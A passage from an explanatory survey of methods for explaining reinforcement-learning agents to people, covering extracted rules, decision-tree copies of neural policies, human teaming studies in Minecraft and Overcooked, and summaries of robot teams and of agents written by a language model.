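The rules that imitated the agent best earned the least reward, though the differences are small and may partly be noise. An operator who wants to understand the agent should still choose the six-level rules, but one who wants to replace it might prefer the two-level rules.

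In Mountain Car, rules with five levels matched 91.6% of the agent's actions and got the car out of the valley in some runs. The rules for pole balancing and moon landing performed poorly when put in control, which the researchers attribute to wrong actions in a few critical states. The lava example illustrated the same weakness of average fidelity.

No people took part in these tests, so they don't show whether anyone can use the answers. The sample answer about tilting an antenna upwards is hard to read because its first condition alone covers interference, signal quality, signal strength, data speed and the current tilt, and more conditions follow.

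### Facts that nobody thought to include

All these methods depend on someone choosing suitable facts. Hayes and Shah's operators name the important variables, and CAPS users write their own predicates. Terra and colleagues automate part of the work by training a small decision tree on each measurement to find the cut-off points that best separate the agent's actions. For the antennas, this raised accuracy to 78.2%, from 67.1% with cut-offs at the median. But automatic cut-offs can conflict with what users mean by a word. If an engineer calls signal quality "high" above 13 decibels but the automatic cut-off is 10, the engineer would misread the summary. The measurements also need names, and the researchers leave image-based agents for future work.

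In the worst case, each added fact doubles the number of groups in a graph. Topin and Veloso's graphs avoided this growth because their size depended mainly on how many steps the agent needed to finish. A team of robots needs a separate graph for each member, and *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) used such graphs as a baseline. Researchers have also mapped the states of language-model agents.

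Contradictory rules are a useful sign that the predicates are too coarse. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, but the same description matches two different actions, the agent must be responding to something the description leaves out. In Terra and colleagues' tests, the average number of conditions that appeared under more than one action fell from 2.9 with two levels to 0.6 with six. The failure of Hayes and Shah's method in pole balancing was informative because it showed that "low" and "high" were not enough to determine what the agent would do. The clustering method always gives an answer, so users also need to see its accuracy.

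A rule can also match every record and still be wrong about what the agent uses. Suppose every door in the robot's records was red, and the robot learned to push anything red while holding the key. The rule "I open the door when I hold the key and I face the door" would have perfect fidelity on those records. But the robot would ignore a white door and push a red cupboard. More records from the same building wouldn't reveal the error. Someone would have to separate being red from being a door, for example by painting a door white and watching the robot.

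## Decision trees shown to a human teammate

Terra and colleagues' rules needed tie-breakers because a state could fit the conditions for several actions or for none. A *decision tree* needs no tie-breakers, because it assigns exactly one action to every state. The reader starts at the top with a yes-or-no question, such as "Do I hold the key?", and follows the branch for the answer to the next question. Each path ends at a *leaf*, which names an action. The tree's *depth* is the largest number of questions on any path, so a tree of depth two has at most four leaves. Of the 34 works in Saulières's survey that copy an opaque policy into a readable form, 17 use a decision tree.

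A decision tree with four leaves is easy to read, but few neural policies can be represented accurately by a tree that small. A teammate also has to read the tree while doing something else.

### Copying a network into a tree

The simplest way to make the copy is to record the network's actions and train a tree on them. But the tree will make mistakes, and these lead it into states the network never visited. If a tree learns to drive from a careful driver, it has no examples of how to steer back from the edge of the road. An older algorithm called DAGGER deals with this by letting the copy act and recording what the original would have done in each state.

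Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed this idea into VIPER, which works in rounds:

1. The latest tree plays several games. In the first round, the network plays instead.
2. The network labels each state in those games with the action it would have chosen.
3. The program adds these examples to the ones from earlier rounds.
4. It draws a training set from the whole collection, favouring states where a wrong action is costly.
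5. It trains a new tree on that set.

After the last round, the program keeps the best tree. The weight in step 4 is:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the state's value under the network's own policy. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so V(s) equals max Q(s, a) and the weight equals the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recorded states are beside lava and have a weight of 23 each, while the other 990 have a weight of 2 each. The lava states then make up 230/2,210 of the training set, or about 10%, instead of 1%. As with clips, the weighting works only if the network's Q-values reflect the danger.

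An example from Bastani and colleagues shows why agreement alone is a poor target. An agent in a corridor should walk left and turn off just before the end to collect a prize, and a slightly smaller prize sits at the right-hand end. A copy that always goes left agrees with the original in every state but one, yet it misses the turning and gets nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but collects the smaller prize. Bastani and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward an algorithm with this weighting can lose, but the proof doesn't extend to decision trees, so the evidence for VIPER comes from experiments.

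The table shows how large the trees were, counting both questions and leaves as nodes.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score in Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER. Both methods needed many extra nodes to win the last point, and VIPER scored 20 out of 21 with only 127. Nobody could keep even 127 nodes in mind during a game, and the tree for the running robot is far too large to read. The state in these tasks was also a short list of measurements. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues extracted seven numbers from the screen, such as the ball's position and speed.

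The researchers wanted trees mainly because a program can check them. The 31-node tree averaged a perfect score over 50 games, but the program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. They added one question at the top of the tree, and the program then proved that the revised tree would never lose the simplified game.

The network didn't have this fault, so the tree would have been a misleading summary if the network had stayed in control. It would have been accurate if it had replaced the network, though the teammate would then have been working with a faulty player. People who show a tree to a teammate therefore need to say which of the two is in control. VIPER's scores measure how well the trees play, which matters most if they replace the network, but not how often the trees choose the same action as the network.

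VIPER doesn't necessarily find the smallest tree for a given score, as *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out. Some policies may not have a good small tree, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that trees copied from such policies perform poorly.

### Trees that have to work together

A tree that copies one agent well may still fail in a team. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *MAVIPER* with a game where two defenders protect two targets from an intruder. One target is a decoy, but the intruder doesn't know which. The defenders succeed if they split up to cover both.

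The researchers first ran VIPER on each agent separately, while networks controlled the others, and called this version IVIPER. Both defenders' trees relied mostly on the position of the real target. A tree like this can do well when paired with a network that adapts to it, but two such trees together tend to leave the decoy uncovered, which also makes it easier for the intruder to work out which target is real.

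MAVIPER trains the trees together. All of them play at once while the program collects examples, and they grow in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a question to a tree, the program estimates what each agent's finished tree would do in each recorded state. It discards the states in which too few agents would act correctly, because one agent's correct action may achieve little if its teammates act incorrectly.

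MAVIPER also changes the weights. Suppose a robot must decide whether to lift its end of a table. If its partner lifts, the wrong choice loses 20 points, but if its partner doesn't, the choice makes no difference. IVIPER uses the action that the partner's network would choose, which here is to lift, and gives the state a weight of 20. MAVIPER averages over the partner's two possible actions and gives it a weight of 10. MAVIPER would therefore give more weight to a state where the wrong choice loses 15 points whatever the partner does.

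This table gives the defenders' success rates with trees of depth four, averaged over five kinds of intruder.

| Defenders | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original networks | 89% |
| Trees from MAVIPER | 77% |
| Trees from IVIPER | 33% |
| Trees trained on recordings of the networks | 24% |

The advantage was smaller elsewhere. When three agents had to cover three targets without colliding, MAVIPER's teams did significantly better at every tree depth, although its trees had no clear advantage when only one agent used a tree. In a predator-prey game, MAVIPER significantly outperformed IVIPER in only two settings. Testing one tree at a time would have hidden most of the difference between the methods. Similarly, a person who reads each robot's tree separately could approve two policies that are each sensible alone but together leave a target unguarded.

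Neither Bastani and colleagues nor Milani and colleagues tested whether people could use the trees.

### What people understood about a robot in Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, showed people the decision tree of a robot working beside them. In the block-building game Minecraft, a person and a robot had to build a four-level house from 89 objects. The robot gathered wood and stone, made planks and tools, and left anything it could spare in a shared chest, but only the person could build. The two couldn't talk, but the person could see the game from the robot's viewpoint in part of the screen.

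The robot used two trees, each of depth two with four leaves. One inferred what the person was doing, such as building or chopping wood. The other combined this inference with facts such as the amount of wood in stock to choose the robot's next task. Paleja and colleagues wrote the trees by hand and adjusted them after a pilot study with 30 people. The trees on the screen were therefore the robot's actual policy, so if they failed to help the person, an inaccurate copy of the policy couldn't be the cause.

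The first experiment measured *situational awareness*, which has three levels. Here is an example of a question for each:

- *Perception*: How much wood is in the chest?
- *Comprehension*: Does the robot take into account whether the person is crafting?
- *Projection*: What will the robot do after its current task?

Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions. In one, they got no explanation. In another, they saw a short phrase naming the robot's current task and its inference about the person, such as "Chop Birch Wood" and "Human is Building". In the third, they saw both trees with the active branches highlighted. Every two minutes, the program interrupted them with nine questions, three for each level.

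Explanations did not significantly affect perception, probably because people could already see both players' views. Both the tree and the phrase improved comprehension, but the tree improved it more (p < 0.05). Only the tree significantly improved projection (p < 0.05). This supports using trees to teach people about an agent, though several comprehension questions were about facts that the tree displayed directly. The participants also had no task besides watching.

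### Building a house while reading a tree

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the robot. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. They built the house alone first, then once under each of the three conditions, in random order. Paleja and colleagues told them that they were working with three different robots, although all three had the same policy. They measured joint performance by the time the team took to finish.

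The solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided people into 17 experts and 13 novices. The novices were slower builders, not beginners. The table compares each explanation with no explanation, and includes results from the people who only watched.

| Result | Short phrase | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, when watching | Better | Better |
| Projection, when watching | No clear gain | Better |
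| Novices' building time | Faster | No clear gain |
| Experts' building time | Slower, both explanations combined | Slower, both explanations combined |

Novices were also significantly faster with the phrase than with the tree, so the explanation that taught people the most about the robot differed from the one that helped them build. Experts who saw explanations of both the robot's inference and its choice of task were slower than experts who saw only the explanation of its choice (p < 0.05). The amount of information made no significant difference for novices.

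Paleja and colleagues attribute the pattern to the attention that reading an explanation takes. Suppose someone glances at the explanation 60 times during a build, and a phrase takes one second to read while a tree takes three. If knowing the robot's plans saves a novice three minutes, the novice finishes two minutes sooner with the phrase but no sooner with the tree. An expert who can already anticipate the robot might save only 30 seconds, and would then finish 30 seconds later with the phrase and two and a half minutes later with the tree.

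This account fits the building times, but the study didn't test it directly. People's ratings of their workload didn't differ significantly between the conditions, which doesn't fit well with an explanation based on mental effort, though people can lose time by looking away without feeling overworked. The researchers measured awareness and building time in separate experiments to avoid interrupting the builders with questions, so we don't know whether the people who understood the robot best built faster. The groups were also small, the researchers drew the line between novices and experts after seeing the solo times, and the main differences in building time were significant only at the 5% level.

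Compared with no explanation, the tree made people rate the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate, but it made neither novices nor experts faster. People also trusted the robot more with a tree, but only in the half of the sample that saw just one of the two trees. A designer going by these ratings would have chosen the tree. As with Ms. Pac-Man and the placebic explanations, people's opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to how well they performed with it.

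### Reading between rounds

The distraction of reading a tree should largely disappear if people study it when they aren't playing. Paleja, Chang and colleagues tried this in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024), using Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soups for a shared score. The cooks have to avoid bumping into each other and duplicating work, such as both fetching a dish for the same soup (*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, 2025).

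A team can score poorly in this game when its members' strategies don't match. In one demonstration, a person placed ingredients on a counter for a trained agent to pick up. The agent froze for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored 0. When the person adopted the agent's strategy, in which each cook worked separately, the team scored 40. A summary of the agent's strategy, given in advance, could prevent such a failure.

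In the main study, 50 people each played four rounds in two kitchens. One kitchen had a barrier that forced the cooks to pass items to each other. In the other, cooks could work separately, but mixed soups earned more and were easier to make by sharing ingredients. Paleja and colleagues made both cooks move at the same time, so that an agent couldn't raise the score just by being fast. Each of the five groups had ten people:

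| Group | Agent | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | The person changes the tree |
| Retraining | Tree | The agent retrains for five minutes, and the person sees the new tree |
| Viewing | Tree | The person sees the unchanged tree |
| Hidden | The same unchanged tree | The person sees nothing |
| Network | Neural network | The person sees nothing |

The cleanest comparison is between the viewing and hidden groups, because both worked with the same agent. Seeing the tree gave no measurable benefit in either kitchen. This suggests that attention isn't the whole problem, but ten people per group is too few to rule out a modest benefit. These trees also contained little to learn, with only two or three leaves after the program removed redundant branches. And because the leaves held probabilities, someone who had memorised the tree couldn't always predict the next action.

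In the kitchen where sharing was optional, people who could edit the tree did significantly better than those who could only look at it. The editing and retraining groups also improved significantly over the four rounds there, while no group did in the kitchen with the barrier. Editing may have helped by improving the agent without improving anyone's understanding of it. Ratings of the editing tool varied widely, with an average of 58 and a standard deviation of 28, and people who already knew decision trees improved more over the rounds in the optional kitchen.

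The network beat every tree group in the kitchen with the barrier, and every group except the editing group in the optional kitchen. But the networks were much stronger from the start. With their training partners, they averaged 403 and 295 points in the two kitchens, compared with 315 and 171 for the trees. Paleja and colleagues had trained the trees directly by reinforcement learning instead of copying a network, and this proved harder than training a network. The network's success therefore shows the value of a capable partner and isn't evidence against explanations. Two simple hand-written programs that shared ingredients scored 408 points in the optional kitchen, and no group came near that score.

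More recent work suggests that readable agents needn't be weaker. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write trees for Overcooked. As with the Minecraft robot, one tree predicts what the partner will do and another chooses the agent's action in response. The program plays with a partner and records where the predictions and actions go wrong. The language model then finds and rewrites a faulty branch, and the program keeps the new version if it scores at least as high as the old one. Once the tree is finished, the agent follows it without consulting the language model.

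Zhang and colleagues tested the trees with unfamiliar AI partners in five kitchens, with the agent in each of two roles, for a total of ten cases. In all ten, the trees scored higher on average than networks trained by the method from the earlier cooking study. They beat all eight rival methods in eight of the ten cases, and both exceptions were in the kitchen where cooks must pass items to each other. The lead over the best rival was often small, for example 182 points to 176.

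The two cooking studies thus conflict on whether a tree has to play worse than a network. The scores with AI partners don't test the earlier finding that people gained nothing from seeing a tree, because an AI partner doesn't read it. To test that finding, researchers would have to repeat the comparison between people who can see the tree and people who can't, with both groups playing beside the same strong agent.

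### When the agent changes

A teammate who has learned a tree may be worse off when it changes, especially if nobody mentions the change. The Minecraft robot used a new tree for choosing tasks in each of the build's five phases. Someone who had worked out when it would fetch stone had to check again in the next phase. Every condition used the same five phases, so the study can't show how much these changes added to the burden of reading the trees.

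In the cooking study, people in the retraining group saw a new tree after each round but had to find the differences themselves. In the optional kitchen, they rated the collaboration as significantly less fluent than people who edited the tree did. This may be because the editors already knew what they had changed, but the groups' agents also differed in other ways. Five minutes of retraining didn't always improve the agent, and when it made the agent worse, Paleja and colleagues kept the earlier version.

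Changes to one agent can also affect its teammates. If a defender's new tree makes it guard the other target while its partner's tree stays the same, both may end up guarding the same target. A person who relied on the old division of labour would have the same problem.

Showing only the changed branch would give the teammate less to read. This suits Zhang and colleagues' method, in which the language model is meant to leave the other branches unchanged. It is harder when a program copies an updated network into a new tree, because a slightly different set of examples can produce a different question at the top even if the agent behaves almost as before. The program should then compare the actions of the old and new trees in the same states. If a robot used to chop wood when fewer than four pieces were in stock, and now does so when there are fewer than six, its teammate only needs a message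 such as "I now also chop wood when there are four or five pieces left."

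## Charts and task-order diagrams for teams of robots

Someone in charge of several robots needs to know what they will do together, such as which robots will share a task and which tasks must wait for others. People can miss this when they read a separate decision tree for each robot, as with MAVIPER's two defenders, whose trees left a target unguarded. Kayla Boggess, Sarit Kraus and Lu Feng have developed summaries of whole teams since 2022. Their first methods assumed that one controller ran all the robots, while their latest allows for robots that each decide for themselves.

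### One controller for three robots

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) uses a simulated rescue mission with a drone and two ground robots. Rescuing a victim takes the drone and one ground robot, while removing an obstacle takes both ground robots. Any robot can fight a fire, but the obstacle blocks the way to it.

The team's policy is *centralised*, meaning that one controller sees every robot's state and chooses actions for all of them. To simplify the states, the researchers described each robot with six predicates, which record whether it had detected and whether it had completed each of the three tasks. Three robots with six predicates each allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, but the trained team reached only 63. The program counted how often the team moved from one combination to another, which gave a model with 63 states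 and 577 transitions. This model resembles an abstract policy graph, except that each state describes the whole team.

A graph with 577 arrows is too complex to read, so the program finds the most probable path from the start of the mission to the end. A path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The program gives each step a length equal to minus the logarithm of its probability, which turns the multiplication into addition. The most probable path is then the shortest one, and a standard route-finding algorithm can find it. For example, a path with steps of 0.9 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.45 and a length of 0.11 + 0.69 = 0.80. A path with two steps of 0.7 has a probability of 0.49 and a length of 0.71, so the algorithm chooses the second path.

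The most probable path in the rescue mission has eight states. The program keeps only the three in which robots complete a task and turns them into a chart:

| Robot | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot 1 | – | Remove obstacle | – |
| Ground robot 2 | Rescue victim | Remove obstacle | – |
| Drone | Rescue victim | – | Fight fire |

The chart makes cooperation easy to see, because robots that share a task have the same entry in the same column. But it shows who did each task on just one path, so a reader could wrongly conclude that only the drone can fight the fire.

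The most probable path may also not be typical. Suppose the team rescues the victim first on one path with a probability of 0.3, and removes the obstacle first on three slightly different paths with a probability of 0.2 each. A chart of the most probable path would show the team rescuing the victim first, although it removes the obstacle first in at least 60% of runs. Adding up the probabilities of all paths that produce the same chart would avoid this problem.

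### Charts and animations of the same path

In a study with 116 people, Boggess and colleagues compared the charts with animations of the most probable path. Each person answered two questions with each format. A typical question was which robots the team needed to remove an obstacle. On average, people answered 1.8 questions correctly with charts and 0.9 with animations.

The comparison is fair because both formats were made from the same path. A chart shows the answer in one column, while someone watching an animation has to notice which robots are at the obstacle when it disappears. The paper's statistics appear to be calculated as if the 464 answers came from 464 people, which overstates their certainty, but such a large difference would probably still be significant under a stricter test.

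People's ratings again did not reflect the difference in performance. They rated the charts significantly higher for completeness, but not for understanding, satisfaction or any of the other four qualities. The researchers suggest that people liked seeing the robots move and complete their tasks.

The same study tested written answers to questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" The researchers first applied Hayes and Shah's method to the whole team. The resulting answer was that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 doesn't detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 doesn't detect the obstacle. This answer brings in the fire and the obstacle but leaves out the drone's need for a partner.

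The improved version filters out facts irrelevant to the rescue and looks only for states in which the drone and a ground robot act together. The user's question then involves 6 facts instead of 18, which cuts the worst-case computation by a factor of more than 300,000. The unfiltered version produced no answer within an hour in four of nine test settings, while the improved version took less than four seconds in all nine, including a warehouse with 19 robots.

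People got 5.2 of 6 questions right with filtered answers and 2.3 with unfiltered ones, and they rated the filtered answers higher on all seven qualities. However, the researchers had told the program which tasks need a partner, so this part of the answer came from the researchers, not from the robots' behaviour. The filter could also hide a real fault, such as the drone abandoning victims whenever ground robot 1 detected a fire.

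### Why the team doesn't follow another plan

An operator who sees the chart may have a different plan in mind. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) lets the operator ask about a sequence of tasks, for example why robots 1 and 2 don't remove the obstacle before robot 2 fights the fire alone. The operator can leave tasks out of the question, and the team can do those tasks at any time.

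The program searches its model of the team for a path that fits the sequence. If it finds one, it reports that the plan is feasible. If not, the plan may still be possible, because the model contains only recorded behaviour. The program therefore runs the policy again from the states furthest along the plan, favouring those it has sampled least. In the researchers' tests, it did this ten times, for up to 50 steps each. If still no path fits, it explains what is wrong with the plan.

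Suppose the operator wants robots 1 and 2 to remove the obstacle, then robot 1 to rescue the victim, then robots 2 and 3 to fight the fire. In this version of the mission, the program finds two faults:

1. The obstacle comes too early, because the team has to fight the fire first. The program moves the fire to the start of the plan and checks again.
2. Robot 1 can't rescue the victim alone. The program adds robot 3 to the rescue, and the plan now works.

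To write each explanation, the program uses the Quine-McCluskey procedure to compare the states in which the team completed the task with the others.

In one study, 88 people saw why one plan would fail and then judged whether another plan was feasible. They averaged 3.1 correct answers out of 4 with this method and 0.6 with a method adapted from work on single agents, which explained only the first fault in a plan and sometimes missed the need for cooperation. In the researchers' example, nobody could work out the answer without the second explanation. The study therefore shows that people can use a full list of faults, but the full list was certain to do better on such questions. Guessing "yes" or "no" would be right half the time, so people with the older explanations must often have been misled or answered "not sure".

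The two kinds of explanation differed mainly in completeness, but people's judgements of how complete they were did not differ significantly. Boggess and colleagues point out that people didn't know how many faults each plan had. Viewers of a highlight reel similarly don't know how much it leaves out.

The program's verdicts can also mislead operators. It calls a plan "feasible" if the plan's probability is above zero, even if the robots follow it only once in 10,000 runs. "Infeasible" means that the program found no matching run, which makes the plan unlikely but not impossible. The explanations can make a habit look like a requirement. If the robots could remove the obstacle first but never did in the recorded runs, the program would still report that they had to fight the fire first.

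### Robots that see only their surroundings

Many teams can't rely on one controller that sees everything, because the robots have limited communication or there are too many of them. In a *decentralised* team, each robot has its own policy and acts on what it can observe. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, from November 2025, extends the researchers' work to such teams. In three of its four test environments, a robot sees only one square in each direction. Each robot records only its own actions and rewards, and the robots share no clock. If one robot's record shows a rescue and another's shows a fire, the records don't show which happened first.

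It would be simple to summarise each robot separately and put the summaries side by side, but the result could be false. Boggess (2025), in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that combining the robots' partial views can give an incomplete picture or produce behaviours that don't exist. Suppose two robots follow one of three plans:

| Share of runs | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
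| 40% | Fights the fire | Rescues the victim |
| 30% | Rescues the victim | Fights the fire |
| 30% | Removes the obstacle | Fights the fire |

Robot 1 fights the fire in 40% of runs and robot 2 in 60%, which makes it the most likely task for each. Separate summaries would therefore show both robots at the fire, which never happens. An operator might then send a human crew to the victim, although a robot already goes there in 70% of runs.

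### Merging the robots' records

The method of 2025 combines the records from one run into a *Hasse diagram*, a drawing that shows which tasks come before which others and leaves out any link that the remaining links already imply. Suppose robot 1 does task A and then C, robot 2 does B and then C, and robot 3 does B and then D. The program reads one record at a time:

| Record | Tasks in the diagram | New links |
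|---|---|---|
| Robot 1: A, C | Add A and C | Start → A, A → C |
| Robot 2: B, C | Add B, and add robot 2 to C | Start → B, B → C |
| Robot 3: B, D | Add D, and add robot 3 to B | B → D |

The finished diagram shows that robots 1 and 2 share C and that robots 2 and 3 share B. A must come before C, because robot 1 did them in that order. But nothing links A and D, so the team may have finished D before, after or at the same time as A. If the team finished one task at a time, five orders fit the diagram, including A, B, C, D and B, D, A, C.

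The program then removes redundant links. This example has none, but if a fourth robot helped only with D, its record would add a link from the start to D. The program would delete that link because the diagram already leads from the start to D through B.

The method assumes that robots finish a shared task at the same moment, and it merges records by task name. Each occurrence of a task therefore needs its own name. If two warehouse robots each delivered a box alone and both recorded "deliver box", the program would show one joint delivery.

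The diagram has gaps because there is no reliable clock. Reliable timestamps would show whether A or D finished first in that run, but not whether the order mattered. An operator could then mistake a chance order for a rule, whereas the diagram at least leaves unrelated tasks unlinked.

### Eight nodes or 534

The researchers compared these diagrams with a separate abstract policy graph for each robot, adapted from CAPS. The table gives the sizes for teams that shared information during training but acted separately afterwards.

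| Largest setting in each environment | Nodes in one diagram | Nodes in the separate graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue: 9 robots, 7 tasks | 8 | 534 |
| Food collection: 9 robots, 9 tasks | 10 | 723 |
| Warehouse: 4 robots, 19 tasks | 20 | 1,274 |
| Doors opened by pressure plates: 7 robots, 6 tasks | 7 | 265 |

The diagram's 8 nodes describe one run, while the 534 nodes in the separate graphs cover 100 runs, so comparing the two counts is misleading. A diagram has one node for each task plus one for the start, so it stays small however varied the team's behaviour is. Diagrams for all 100 rescue runs would have 800 nodes, more than the separate graphs. One diagram is easier to read than nine graphs with about 59 nodes each, but it is smaller partly because it leaves out the other 99 runs.

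The researchers then tested the summaries with 20 people. Participants saw tables of who did which task, with a list of ordering rules taken from the diagrams, instead of the diagrams themselves. They saw the three most frequent plans from 100 runs, each with its likelihood, and a red border marked the most frequent. For comparison, they used the separate graphs, with each robot's most likely sequence highlighted. The questions covered which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another.

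People answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs (p ≤ 0.01), in about the same time. This is good evidence that a joint summary makes teamwork easier to understand. The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the ordering rules, because the new summaries also replaced flowcharts with tables and text.

Completeness was the only one of seven qualities that people rated significantly higher (p ≤ 0.04), even though the researchers had told them how many questions they got right before asking for the ratings. Seven independent ratings would produce at least one significant result by luck about 30% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may have liked the familiar flowchart style of the separate graphs.

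### A guarantee that covers one run

The researchers prove that each diagram is correct and complete. *Correct* means that no path through the diagram puts a robot's tasks in a different order from its record. *Complete* means that each robot's full sequence of tasks appears along at least one path.

The proof follows from how the program builds the diagram. It links each pair of consecutive tasks in a robot's record, so the whole sequence forms a path. It deletes a link only if another route connects the same two tasks, so a path through the whole sequence remains. A path with two of a robot's tasks in the wrong order would contradict the links from that robot's record.

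In the example, this guarantees that the diagram shows robot 1 doing A before C, as it did in that run. If robot 1 does C first in the next run, the program will draw a second diagram with the link reversed, and both diagrams will be correct. "Must come before" is therefore too strong for a link from a single run. An order that holds in every recorded run is more likely to be a rule, though the robot might still be able to do the tasks in either order.

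This limit matters because the largest rescue team produced 100 different diagrams in 100 runs. The researchers suggest simulating many runs and showing the operator a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one, but here that choice would be arbitrary because no diagram occurred twice. Showing the top three, as in the 20-person study, would cover three of the 100 runs. The lack of repeats also suggests that no diagram was common, because one with a 5% chance of occurring in each run would have had a 96% chance of appearing at least twice.

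The 100 diagrams had only six different numbers of links, which the paper presents as a sign of regular structure. But two diagrams can have the same number of links and show opposite behaviour, as A → B → C and C → B → A do, so knowing that a run's diagram will have eight links wouldn't help an operator decide where to send an ambulance.

Some of the variety may be harmless. Each node names the robots that did the task, so if robot 4 replaces robot 5 at a fire, the diagram counts as new even if the order of tasks stays the same. The operator can restrict the diagram to certain robots or tasks, such as those nearby, which should produce more repeats. For the whole team, a more useful summary would pool the runs and report how often each order occurred, for instance that the team put out the fire before reaching the victim in 97 of 100 runs. The records may not show the order in every run,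 so the summary should also report how many runs were unclear.

### What "may" means in an answer

The program pools many runs when it answers questions. It uses missing links in the diagrams to separate what must happen from what may happen. In the example with three robots, an operator could ask when robots 1 and 2 do task C. Tasks A and B both lead to C, so the program reports that the team must complete them first. Task D has no link to C in either direction, so the program adds that D "may" need to be complete.

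Here "may" means that D could be a real requirement whose order the records don't show, or could have nothing to do with C. The researchers include such tasks so that the program doesn't miss a requirement, but as a result an operator may wait for D when C could go ahead.

The length of the answers depended heavily on the setting. For the largest rescue team, the program gave 9 certain conditions and 2 uncertain ones, compared with 54 conditions from an older method that answered for each robot separately and merged the results. For the largest warehouse team, it gave no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones. That was shorter than the older method's list of 267, but a list of 153 conditions that may be necessary would be little help.

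Certainty can also be misleading when the program reports what happens after a task. It lists as certain every task that came directly afterwards in any recorded run, even if it did so in only one run out of 100. In the largest food-collection setting, which had nine tasks, the answer listed all eight tasks other than the one in the question as certain. A count beside each task would show which usually came next.

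In a separate study, 21 people used the answers in a rescue mission with four robots and four tasks. They got significantly more questions right about when a task happens, why it doesn't happen and what comes next than they did with the older method (p ≤ 0.01 for each). They also rated the new answers higher on all seven qualities and took no longer to respond.

The questions favoured the new method, however. In one, people had to select every task that *could* follow a check of the stairs, and only the new method's answers listed the uncertain tasks. As in the study of alternative plans, people did better partly because only one of the explanations contained what they needed. The result still matters for operators because it shows that people can use a few "may" conditions, though it doesn't show that they could use 153.

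### Questions without a mission

The people in these four studies, recruited through university mailing lists, answered survey questions about simulated missions and did not work with the robots. The 2025 paper proposes a more demanding use, in which an operator in the field gets summaries from live records and decides which tasks are urgent and where to send help. The Minecraft experiments showed that answering questions about a robot and working with it can be very different tests, since a decision tree improved people's answers but did not make them build faster beside the robot.

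In a live mission, unlike in a survey, the operator also has to notice when the robots depart from the expected plan, which could happen early and often with a team that never repeats itself. Boggess mentions a study in which displaying summaries in augmented reality improved people's performance and satisfaction, but gives no figures. Researchers could test this directly by having an operator send a medic to meet the robots at the victim, with a joint summary in some missions and separate graphs in others. They could then measure how long the victim waits for treatment.

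## Text summaries written by a language model

The programs that answer questions about robots fill in templates, so they can only report facts that someone defined in advance. A language model can describe behaviour that nobody thought to define. For example, given a long record of an agent's behaviour, it might write that the agent follows the right-hand wall, but that description could be false.

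Admoni and colleagues developed SySLLM, a method in which a language model describes an agent's whole strategy in prose. They released it in March 2025 and presented a revised version at a conference in May 2026. They tested it on seven agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and two in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the summaries.

### From observations to prose

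MiniGrid agents receive their observations as grids of numbers. A rule-based program turns each observation into a *caption*, for example that the agent is facing a locked door and has a key to its left. It also puts the agent's action into words, such as "move forward". It stores both with the run number, step number and reward so far. The steps stay in order, so the language model's input shows what happened before and after each action.

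The researchers recorded 50 runs for each MiniGrid agent, or roughly 1,000 steps for an agent that usually finishes in about 20. They put the whole record into a prompt that also explained the task and listed what to look for, including recurring patterns, ways of dealing with obstacles and the agent's field of vision.

Crafter runs are longer, and their captions also cover the agent's tools, health and nearby threats, so the record can exceed the model's input limit. When it does, SySLLM splits the record into parts that fit, has the model summarise each part, and then has it summarise the summaries. If the summaries are still too long, it repeats the process. For Crafter, the researchers recorded five runs per agent and had the model summarise each run separately before combining the summaries.

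Staging can lose patterns that only show up across runs. If an agent runs out of food once in every run, the model may leave this out of each of the five summaries as a single slip. The final stage would then have no evidence that it happened every time.

A language model gives a different answer each time, so the researchers generated ten summaries from the same prompt and chose one. A second model, called an *embedding model*, turned each summary into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The program averaged the ten lists and measured each summary's distance from the average:

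dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖

Here φ(Tᵢ) is the list for summary i, and c is the average. The program chose the summary fifth-closest to the average. For example, if five summaries had a single number each, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11, the average would be 5 and the distances from it would be 4, 3, 1, 2 and 6. The middle distance is 3, so the program would choose the summary at 2.

The researchers found that summaries close to the average tended to make general statements, while those further away had more specific details, and they wanted a balance between the two. But this step compares the summaries only with one another, so if all ten contain the same false claim, the chosen summary will too. It may also contain a false claim that the other nine don't, because the program picks one whole summary instead of combining the points they share.

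### Checking the claims

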